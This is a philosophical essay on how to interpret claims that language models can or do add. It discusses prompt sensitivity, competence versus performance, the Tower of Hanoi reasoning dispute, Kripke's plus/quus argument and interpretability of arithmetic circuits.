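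Luck can also inflate the best prompt's score. If the model's true success rate is 90% with each of 50 prompts, and the tester tries each prompt on its own random set of 100 sums, there is about a 70% chance that at least one prompt will score 96 or more. Reporting that score would overstate how well the model does with that prompt. The tester can correct for this by testing the best prompt again on new sums.

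We could also replace "some conditions" with something stricter. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, argues that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. This handles flukes well and explains how one person can have more of an ability than another. But it is hard to see how to count situations when they are prompts. In the worked example, one prompt out of two gives reliable addition. If the tester adds ten rewordings of the plain prompt that do no better, the proportion falls to one in twelve, though the model has not changed.

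Counting only normal conditions doesn't help much either. Kittle imagines two people, Mary and Marty, who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but Mary only while listening to heavy metal and Marty only while listening to classical music. It would be odd to call either kind of music normal for memorising cards. Similarly, the prompt that works best for one model can make another do worse. Harding and Sharadin therefore think a fair comparison should give each model the prompt that suits it, whereas many evaluators give every model the same one.

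Kittle concludes that the relevant conditions depend on what the speaker means. When Ann asks her brother whether their frail father is able to walk to the car, she means 50 metres on a flat driveway, and her brother knows it. People who talk about models often share much less background. A researcher may say "it can add" with the best of 50 prompts in mind, while a customer may take the claim to be about the product on the website. The worry about generous conditions doesn't defeat the view, so long as the person making the claim also states the conditions.

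### From "can" to "does"

A person may be able to do something that they would do only in unusual conditions. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, in *I Believe I Can*, describe Susie, a small child who speaks English. She is able to say "Every art, inquiry, action, and pursuit is thought to aim at some good", since she knows how to speak and could repeat it. But she would say it only in very unusual circumstances, so it would be wrong to claim that she says such things.

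A claim about what a model does is a claim about its propensity, so whether it is true depends on the conditions the model usually meets. Suppose nine in ten users of the adding model ask plainly, and one in ten asks it to work step by step. On the figures above, it will answer correctly about 71% of the time (0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 94%). The claim that it adds is therefore doubtful, even though it can add on Harding and Sharadin's analysis.

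Their protocol discards the 15 of 100 plain-prompt outputs that weren't attempts to add, though users would still receive them. Excluding these outputs makes sense when measuring what the model is capable of, but a description of what it does has to include them. Harding and Sharadin themselves suggest that testers who care about behaviour in practice should measure and report how often a model attempts the task.

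Measuring propensities is harder than it sounds, because more is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a very reckless one will go for the $500, so both will choose badly. To capture this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question an "ideal band" running from *l* to *u*, and model the chance of success as

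P = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here θ is the model's level of the trait, *a* sets how sharply the chance of success falls at the edges of the band, and *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. At either edge, the chance of success is about one half. If we remove the upper edge, the formula becomes a standard one for capabilities, in which a higher θ never lowers the chance of success.

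They measured four traits in 12 models: caution about risk, introversion, willingness to answer beyond what one knows, and an artificial preference for red over blue. For each trait they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would probably reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Without any special instructions, the models differed a good deal. On the risk scale, where negative numbers mean risk-seeking, Meta's Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and a small DeepSeek model scored 1.10. The band for the $10 question runs from −3 to 1, so Llama would be just inside the lower edge and the DeepSeek model just above the upper one.

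The researchers also tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They trained classifiers on ratings of what each question demands, first using 18 capabilities alone and then adding propensities. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On benchmarks not used in training, adding propensities raised this score by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the average gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

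These effects are small, perhaps because exam questions leave little room for a model's tendencies to matter. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect these tendencies to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but they have not yet tested this.

They also found that most of these tendencies are easy to shift with system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message. When they prompted a model to show more or less of a trait, the trait's measured level usually followed the instruction closely, though GPT-4o's introversion was harder to shift. A company that measures its model's caution without a system prompt but ships the model with one should therefore measure again with the prompt before describing the product as cautious.

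## The view that errors can be set aside as limits on performance

Most people who can add would make a mistake if they added two 500-digit numbers by hand in one sitting. We would still say that they can add numbers of any length, and blame the mistake on tiredness or a dropped carry. Some people think we should judge models the same way. On this view, a model that has the rule for addition does add, and its errors only show the limits under which it works.

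This view goes further than crediting a model with whatever it does under suitable conditions. A tester can look for those conditions, but nobody can give a model unlimited memory or guarantee that it will never slip.

The view comes from Chomsky, who wanted a theory of what speakers know about their language. In 1965 he based it on an ideal speaker who never forgets, gets distracted or makes a slip. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is a grammatical sentence, but most readers lose track of it. Given time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. In Chomsky's view, they know the rule for putting one clause inside another and only lack the memory to apply it easily at that depth.

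In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. Because it is controversial to say that a machine "knows" a rule, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence without mentioning knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They think researchers watch for models that perform well without competence, as a student who cheats can, but tend to overlook models that have the competence and still fail, as an anxious student can.

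### Whether more time helps

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that models have no competence separate from their performance, so when a model gets a sentence wrong, the fault is in its knowledge. People who misread a sentence often correct themselves on a second reading, but GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, did not when Katzir tested it. He gave it a sentence much like the one about the mouse, and it called the sentence nonsensical. When he told it to think a bit longer, it apologised and repeated its answer.

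This was a weak test of whether time helps, because GPT-3.5 did not work through any more steps before its second answer than before its first. Nearly all language models are Transformers, networks that do a limited amount of computation for each token they produce. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that this is too little for many problems that need a sequence of steps. A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Later "reasoning" models learn in training to do this at length, and they often do better when allowed to write more.

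Geiping and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf describe, built a model that can repeat its internal computation before producing a word. One test sentence said that someone needed larger jars for a craft project because something was "too big", and the model had to fill in what. With the same weights and question, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

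So Katzir's claim is false for at least some models. But he was right to ask whether more time helps, since we excuse people's errors largely because they do better with more time.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, is more cautious about applying the distinction between competence and performance to models. He accepts that poor testing can make a model look worse than it is, but doesn't think this is quite what linguists mean by the distinction. He sees a closer parallel in models that compute the right thing internally while something else inside them determines the output.

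### How a capable model can fail

Millière and Rathkopf describe three causes of failure that can hide a competence:

- *Auxiliary task demands* are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.
- *Computational bottlenecks* are limits on how much processing the model can do before it answers.
- *Mechanistic interference* occurs when one process inside the model disrupts another that would have given the right answer.

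Tests of grammar provided early evidence of auxiliary demands. A researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or measure the probability it gives each. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared these methods on six models, the largest from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For example, they could check whether a model expected "is" or "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask it which word was likely to come next. Measuring probabilities generally gave results as good as or better than asking. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its own probabilities.

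Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answers to questions about grammar don't show that it lacks the grammar. They cited an early version of Katzir's article as an example of drawing a large conclusion from such questions. Hu and Frank (2024) later found that the extra demands of such questions hide the abilities of smaller models in particular. Katzir could reply that a sentence's probability is different from its grammaticality, a distinction he draws. Comparing two sentences that differ in a single word reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it.

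Andrew Lampinen found a similar problem in a comparison of models with people. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) had reported that people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people had been tested on. According to Millière, later and larger models such as GPT-4 make almost no grammatical mistakes, so few researchers would now test grammar to find a leading model's limits.

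Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question, but it can be hard to say which demands qualify. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models did badly without a programming tool. Counting is arguably independent of analogy, but a critic could say that finding the next letter is part of solving this analogy.

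Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, propose that a failure does not count against an ability if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. Their example is the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so never receive the letters separately. They compare this to a problem of perception.

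Interference is harder to see from a model's outputs. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Millière and Rathkopf report that the network developed a correct general method while it still held memorised answers, and that it gave wrong answers to new sums until further training removed the memorised ones.

### How small errors compound

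A model that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail nearly every long task. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and *n* discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. She moves the top *n* − 1 discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, and then moves the others on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

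Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and one wrong move spoils the solution. Its chance of solving the puzzle is then *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
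| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its score falls from 97% with five discs to almost nothing with fifteen, even though it follows the same correct rule throughout. So when a score collapses, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model has the correct rule or a bad one that happens to work for small towers.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, applies the same formula to tokens. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has less than a 37% chance of producing 10,000 in a row without an error. He gives this figure partly to warn against relying on it, since the calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected. If a model caught and fixed nine errors in ten, its results would move one column to the right in the table, and its chance of solving ten discs would rise from 36% to 90%.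 Researchers have since built a system that checks each step and has made over a million Hanoi moves without an error.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many readers took as proof that models can't reason. The researchers gave models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, and made each one harder by adding pieces. They mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

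The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Both scored close to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, though most were well below their output limit. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities. The models are now well over a year old, so their scores are poor evidence about current ones, but the argument over what the scores meant is still useful.

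Lawsen objected that long solutions exceed the limit on output. He allows about ten tokens per move, so a list for twelve discs fits at roughly 41,000 tokens, but one for thirteen, at 82,000, is too long. (His first version put the limit at around seven discs because he wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step.) But most of the models' accuracy collapsed before nine discs, and a list for eight needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen admits this, and suggests that models stop early because the list is getting long. In one replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long".

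Limits on output length may explain some failures, but in their revised paper Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move usually comes early. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, it comes around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Cutting a correct list short would leave it incomplete, but wouldn't put an illegal move in the middle.

Lawsen's second objection, that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible, was right. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, six or more pairs cannot cross, yet the original study scored models as failing these cases. Shojaee and colleagues now use only smaller cases. They add that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, even though three pairs need only 11 crossings.

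Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but the solution is repetitive, because two pairs can row over and one pair row back until everyone is across. The same model consistently failed the Tower of Hanoi with about eight or more discs. The eight-disc solution is similar in length to the one for 100 pairs, so length alone can't explain the difference.

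Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with fifteen discs. They did so in under 5,000 tokens and with what he calls very high accuracy, though he admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He takes this to show that the models understand the solution and fail only at typing it out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data. They compare the test to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

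Both sides have a point because they are defending different claims. A correct program is good evidence that a model can produce a procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, perhaps from memory. It is much weaker evidence that the model can carry out the procedure move by move, which is what the Apple study tested.

### Which errors we can set aside

If we could attribute any failure to a limit on performance, every model would count as competent at everything. To excuse an error this way, we should have evidence of the limit other than the error. Removing or easing the limit should then improve performance by roughly as much as the explanation predicts. We should also make the same allowance for people.

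The adding model from earlier passes easily. Its length limit is a setting that anyone can look up, and three unfinished sums came out right when the tester doubled the limit. We don't say that a person who ran out of paper can't add. The explanation of the "strawberry" error also identifies a limit that we can check separately, since anyone with access to the tokeniser can see how it splits the word. We could test the explanation further by putting spaces between the letters and seeing whether the model then counts correctly.

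The excuses are weaker for the Tower of Hanoi. To make the output limit matter less, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position already reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four discs and often went back and forth between legal moves without making progress. Breaking up the task should have helped if output length were the main problem, although it doesn't prevent errors from compounding.

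Errors might also be random slips, since models normally pick each token partly at random. A tester can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. When Shojaee and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1, it did slightly worse, failing at eight discs, where it had previously succeeded 18.2% of the time. This is evidence against blaming the random choice of tokens, though a model that always picks the most likely token can still be wrong.

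R1's original scores fit a constant error rate. An 18.2% success rate over 255 moves implies about 99.3% accuracy per move, and at that accuracy R1 would solve nine discs only about 3% of the time. We would expect fewer than one success in 25 attempts, and R1 did collapse at nine discs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores don't fit this view. It solved the five-disc puzzle almost perfectly, but its accuracy collapsed at eight discs. The first 31 moves of the eight-disc puzzle repeat the five-disc puzzle, since they move only the five smallest discs. The next move shifts the sixth disc, and the 31 after that put the same five back on top of it. If Claude solved five discs 97% of the time and applied the same rule here, it would reach move 63 without an error in about 94% of attempts. Its first error typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests that something changed when the tower got taller.

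*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes an attempt at the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The model made 22 correct moves, tried to put disc 5 on a peg that held disc 3, and continued with invalid moves until it announced at move 63 that it had finished. The puzzle needs 127 moves, and 63 is the number for six discs. Perhaps a memory limit made the model lose track of where the discs were, but so far the only evidence of that limit is the error it is supposed to explain. A tester could check by showing the model the full position after every move and seeing whether the errors stop.

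A person normally solves the puzzle with the discs in front of her, so she can see the position. If we asked her to dictate 255 moves with no discs or notes, she would probably fail too, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't understand the puzzle. Millière warns against demanding near-perfect scores from models while ignoring people's mistakes. But we excuse the person partly because we expect her to do much better once she has the discs, and a model's defenders need evidence of a similar improvement.

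Even a successful test supports only part of the idealisation. If doubling the space for working lets a model add numbers twice as long, and doubling it again has the same effect, we have good reason to attribute its earlier failures to a lack of space. We can repeat this until we run out of computing power. But "it adds" is supposed to cover sums too long for any computer to store, and no one can test a model, or a person, on those.

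## Kripke's objection to idealised dispositions

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", when addition covers infinitely many sums and she will only ever do a few of them. He rejected the answer that she would give the right sum under ideal conditions, which is close to what people say when they set a model's errors aside. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules and attributed it to an imaginary sceptic, without endorsing it.

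### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some limit like this, and Kripke chose a low one to keep the example simple. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. The sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57.
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

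Every sum you have done so far fits both functions. Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic lets us use any fact about your past behaviour or your mind.

Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* lists among the possible answers that you learned a method, which was to write the numbers in columns, start from the right and carry. But these instructions are also made of words, and you have applied "carry" to only a limited number of cases, so the sceptic can suggest that you meant something odd by that too.

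Kripke argues that we can't answer the sceptic by saying that plus is a simpler hypothesis than quus, because simplicity only helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact. Simplicity is more useful for predicting how a model will answer an untested sum, because there is a fact about what it will answer.

### Why dispositions don't settle it

A more promising answer is that you were already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. This answer also seems natural for a language model, whose weights fix the probability of each answer to any prompt it can take in. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that we can't infer from them what anyone ought to answer.

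Boghossian (1989) explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that if I mean addition by "plus", there are infinitely many truths about how I should use the word, but my dispositions are finite because I exist for a finite time. Some numbers are so long that just asking for their sum could take more than a lifetime, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it agrees with plus on every pair of numbers small enough for me to have any disposition to add them.

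We can say roughly where that limit is for a model. Suppose its context window, the most text it can handle at once, is 8,192 tokens, and each digit takes one token. Two 3,000-digit numbers and their sum won't fit. A function that agrees with plus on every sum that fits and gives 5 for all others matches the model's dispositions just as well as plus does.

The problem with mistakes also arises with small numbers. Some people regularly forget to carry. If they mean whatever function matches the answers they are disposed to give, they never make a mistake in calculating it. The same goes for the model that got a two-digit sum wrong whenever a carry ran through a nine. We want to say that it adds badly, but on a simple dispositional account it correctly computes a different function.

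The last objection is that being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it the right one. As Boghossian says, people can be disposed to use words incorrectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers read Kripke as saying that a word's meaning obliges people to use it in certain ways, while others deny that meaning creates such obligations.

### Ideal conditions

The usual reply appeals to what you would answer if you had enough memory, time and attention. Kripke responds that nobody knows what that would be. To add two numbers with a trillion digits each, you would need a much larger brain or a much longer life, and either might drive you mad or lead you to start answering 5.

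Specifying that the enlarged brain must leave you able to carry out your intention to add would rule this out, but it assumes you had that intention, which is what the sceptic questions. Mistakes raise the same difficulty. If ideal conditions are defined as those in which you give the sum, then you give the sum in them by definition, and so would someone who meant quus.

Kripke treats the enlarged brain as science fiction, but engineers enlarge models all the time. When they raise the limit on output, the weights stay the same, and a tester can see what happens. Other enlargements are more like Kripke's. An engineer who adds layers to the network has to choose weights for them. She could train the new layers until the larger model adds correctly, but we would mainly learn about the training. If she filled them with random numbers, the model would probably produce nonsense. We could not learn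 from either result what the original model "would have" said with more layers.

### Adding machines

Kripke also argues that we can't settle the matter by pointing to an ordinary calculator as something that embodies addition, even if people don't. A calculator is also finite, and when its wires melt or its gears slip, it gives answers that aren't sums. In Kripke's view, we can call this a malfunction only because we know what the designer intended. Another designer might have wanted the gear to slip at exactly that point, and the same machine would then be working correctly.

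Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, infers from Kripke's objection that we can't tell from a machine's behaviour alone whether it is following its program correctly, even when its answer is correct. A machine that answers 125 to 68 + 57 might be following a program for addition, or following some other program badly.

The philosopher John Burgess traces part of the dispute to an ambiguity in the word "function", which the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines as an activity or purpose "natural to or intended for a person or thing". We can ask what a calculator is intended to do, but it is less clear whose intention we should ask about when a network has learned from examples.

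Engineers designed the chip and the software that multiplies the model's numbers. If a stray particle flips a bit in the chip's memory and the model answers 67 to 23 + 34, we can call that a malfunction in Kripke's sense, because the hardware did not do what its designers meant it to. But if the hardware works perfectly and the model drops a carry, every multiplication has still come out as the engineers intended, and they wrote no instruction to carry that the model could have failed to follow.

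Appealing to the training objective instead of the designer has two problems. For much of training, the objective is to predict existing text, so if that text contains common arithmetic mistakes, a model that repeats them does well by this standard. The objective also scores only finitely many examples, and a suitable version of quus would score as well as plus on all of them. Some philosophers explain the function of a heart by saying that hearts exist today because they pumped blood in the past. Applying this account to a model leads to the same problem, because training selected the model on the basis of finitely many sums.

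Developers can do better by training a model on sums that a separate program grades. The program's author wrote it to check addition, so the model's answers can now be wrong by a standard that someone intended. But that standard applies to the answers, and it doesn't imply that the model contains a procedure for adding that sometimes fails.

Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for a fact inside the speaker. We say that someone means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, point out that a speaker is held to an ongoing practice, while a model under test is judged only against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. They add that the practice determines which answers are correct "without telling us what capacity produces"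 them.

When a user types "68 + 57", the plus sign means what the user means by it, so 5 is wrong whatever the weights contain. Kripke's objection about what one ought to answer therefore matters less for claims about models than for a theory of what people mean. But we can't tell from the user's meaning whether a wrong answer is a mistake by a model that adds or the normal output of one that doesn't, and people who set errors aside need to know which it is.

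### Gases, glasses and columns

In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Jerry Fodor thought that Kripke asked too much of idealisation. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no space and don't attract each other. Physicists accept the law even though nobody knows what a world with such molecules would be like. So we can accept that someone would add correctly under ideal conditions without knowing what she would be like with an enormous brain.

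Physicists have good reasons to trust the gas law, though. At room temperature and normal atmospheric pressure, carbon dioxide departs from it by about half a percent, and at a tenth of that pressure by about a twentieth of a percent. Physicists can explain the difference by the size of the molecules and the forces between them, and can describe low pressure without mentioning the law. Fodor's comparison helps a model's defender who has similar evidence, such as errors that become steadily rarer as the model gets more room for its working. It doesn't help her if she can describe the ideal conditions only as the ones in which the model gets the sum right.

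Simon Blackburn (1984) answered the point about finitude with the example of a glass. A fragile glass is finite, but it would break if someone struck it at any of infinitely many places and times, so a finite thing can have a disposition with infinitely many possible manifestations. However, the glass doesn't need to be larger to break tomorrow instead of today, whereas a model needs more tokens or more layers to add longer numbers.

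C. B. Martin and John Heil, in *Rules and Powers* (1998), argued that a power is a real feature of a thing even if it never shows because the right partner is missing. Salt is soluble even in a world without water. Similarly, someone might have the power to add numbers too long for her to read in her lifetime. That seems right, but the sceptic can ask how we know that her power is for adding. We know what salt does in water because we have put other salt in water. Nobody can run that experiment with numbers that nobody can read, so we would need to know enough about the structure behind the power to work out what it would do.

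Jared Warren develops the dispositional answer in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), suggesting that a disposition to add can be made up of simpler ones. In column addition, each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Someone who is disposed to get these right, write down the carry and move one column to the left is thereby disposed to add numbers of any length, even if she would die before finishing some of them.

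This is probably the best reply, because it replaces a question about enormous brains with questions we can investigate. The sceptic can still say that "move one column to the left" might mean "move left until column one million, then write 5". But if the process that handles a column responds only to that column's digits and the incoming carry, column one million is the same sort of case as column three.

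We can't take this for granted in a language model, because the network also receives information about each token's position in the text. Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. It got 76% of new sums right within that range and none with 21 to 24 digits. When they gave it position markers that line up matching digits, its accuracy rose to 92% within the range, 73% at 21 or 22 digits and 34% at 23 or 24. The markers contain no information about carrying, so part of the original failure came from treating a new column as a different kind of case. Warren's account requires that the adder not do this.

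Boghossian raises a different difficulty. Whether someone applies the word "horse" to an animal depends on her other beliefs, and endlessly many combinations of beliefs could lead her to apply it to a cow. To list the conditions in which she would apply it only to horses, we would have to exclude all of these combinations, and it is hard to see how to do that without already relying on what she means. Prompts create a similar problem for models. Endlessly many texts placed before a sum could lead a model to answer it wrongly, and a tester couldn't apply the condition "no misleading text" without knowing the right answers. But the tester can avoid the problem by naming the prompt she used and limiting her claim to that prompt.

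### Testing models on rules

Barman and colleagues take Kripke's argument as a reason to change how we test models. A model's correct answers on a benchmark are still a finite list of uses, however many unfamiliar problems the benchmark contains. They propose testing whether a model can form a general rule from a particular case and keep applying it as the cases get larger. They tested ten open models, ranging from 135 million parameters to the 70 billion of Meta's Llama 3.1.

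The main test used 214 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, each paired with a new problem of the same structure. In one, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to produce the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. In a separate request, the researchers gave it its own formula and asked it to solve the paired problem, which was to work out the income of a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day. They also asked it to solve the laboratory problem directly, and repeated the test with the largest number in each problem scaled up to 13 digits.

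| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the new problem directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Applies its own formula | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| Applies its own formula, with larger numbers | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The two models look almost equally good at solving the problems, but one is much better at using its own formula. This finding is useful because the ordinary score would not have shown it.

The drop with larger numbers is harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems, then got 181 of these right with the ordinary numbers but only 90 with the larger ones. The problem was probably arithmetic on 13-digit numbers without a calculator, although it looks like a model that has a rule and can't apply it. Direct solving also fell, to 36.4%, or 45.3% when the researchers listed the values for the model, so using a formula made little difference. The scoring was also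 strict, since a rounded answer counted as wrong if the exact one was a fraction whose decimals never end.

Another experiment shows that a model can do much better when it writes out its steps. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a numbered procedure of one to five simple operations on numbers from 1 to 9. When they asked for only the final answer, it was right 27.5% of the time, although it got 99.6% of the individual calculations right when they were asked separately. When they asked for the intermediate results as well, it was right 97.2% of the time. A tester who saw only the 27.5% might well have concluded that the model couldn't combine operations.

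The test closest to Kripke's example, and to Warren's answer, used addition. The prompt contained a complete procedure for adding two numbers column by column, and the model had to write down the state of the calculation after every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 82% to 0%. If the risk of error were the same in every column, Qwen's score would fall to about 48% and Llama's to about 25%, so compounding errors could explain most of Qwen's decline but not Llama's.

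Barman and colleagues then checked the written steps. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the procedure. (According to an appendix, no execution was correct even under a more lenient comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the 24.) Over all lengths up to 50 digits, the model removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps. But it got the carry right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same value, and the next digit of the answer 14.2% of the time. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step and ended with a record that gives 100,000, but then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

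So the model did not follow the rule in the prompt, and a tester who looked only at its answers would not have noticed. On Warren's account, it lacked the component dispositions for that procedure, at least when asked to write it out in this form. It might still have added in some other way, as a student who dislikes her teacher's method may do the sum in her head and fill in the boxes carelessly. Oddly, the prompt with the procedure helped with the longest numbers. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39% right with it, 26% when asked only for the sum and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way.

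### A sceptical argument and an ordinary one

Barman and colleagues say that a model which has learned only the patterns in its training data will fail on longer numbers "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But Kripke's argument doesn't predict any score. It would apply equally to a model that answered every sum correctly for numbers of up to a million digits, because some version of quus would agree with all of those answers. It also applies to people, so if it were a reason to deny that models add, it would be a reason to deny that anyone does.

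The experiments tested whether models that succeed on small cases also succeed on larger ones. Under the conditions tested, these models often did not. This is good evidence against inferring from a model's scores on five-digit addition that it can add 35-digit numbers, and it does not depend on Kripke's argument.

Barman and colleagues make clear that the conditions were also unfavourable. They turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode and capped the length of the output, and none of the models had a calculator. All ten models came out in 2024 or 2025 and are well below the 2026 frontier, so their scores don't show what the best current models can do. With a tool for running code, even a modest model could get 35-digit sums right by passing them to the tool, but the claim that it adds would then be about the model and the tool together.

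Barman and colleagues also suggest that a system that follows a rule should get worse gradually as cases grow, because of limits such as memory, and that a sudden collapse suggests there was no rule. Qwen3-32B is hard to judge by this test. Its accuracy declined about as fast as we would expect from a reliable adder that makes occasional slips, but most of its correct answers did not come from the steps it wrote down. We can't tell from its scores or its written steps how it got those answers.

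## The view that the internal mechanism settles the claim

On the fourth view, we most need to know how a model such as Qwen3-32B arrives at its sums. We can say "it adds" once we have found the process that produces the answers and can use it to predict what would happen with inputs nobody has tried. An engineer can do this with a calculator's circuit diagram. She sees that each column's circuit adds two digits and passes a carry to the next, so she knows before anyone presses a key that the calculator will get 38 + 25 right.

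Jared Warren's reply to Kripke depended on an adder treating column one million like column three, and defenders of this view propose to look inside and check. Nobody has a circuit diagram for what a language model learns, so researchers try to reconstruct one from its weights and the activity of its artificial neurons. They guess what a group of neurons computes, then test the guess by switching the group off or replacing its activity with activity recorded on a different question. If the answer changes as they predicted, the group probably helps to produce it. Without this test, they may have found only information that the model contains but doesn't use.

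### Addition on a clock face

The clearest success involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means starting again at 0 after 112. The network turns the numbers into angles, adds the angles and converts the sum back into a number. Millière and Rathkopf use this experiment as their example of interference.

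A clock with seven positions, 0 to 6, is enough to show the method. On this clock, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is two more than 7.

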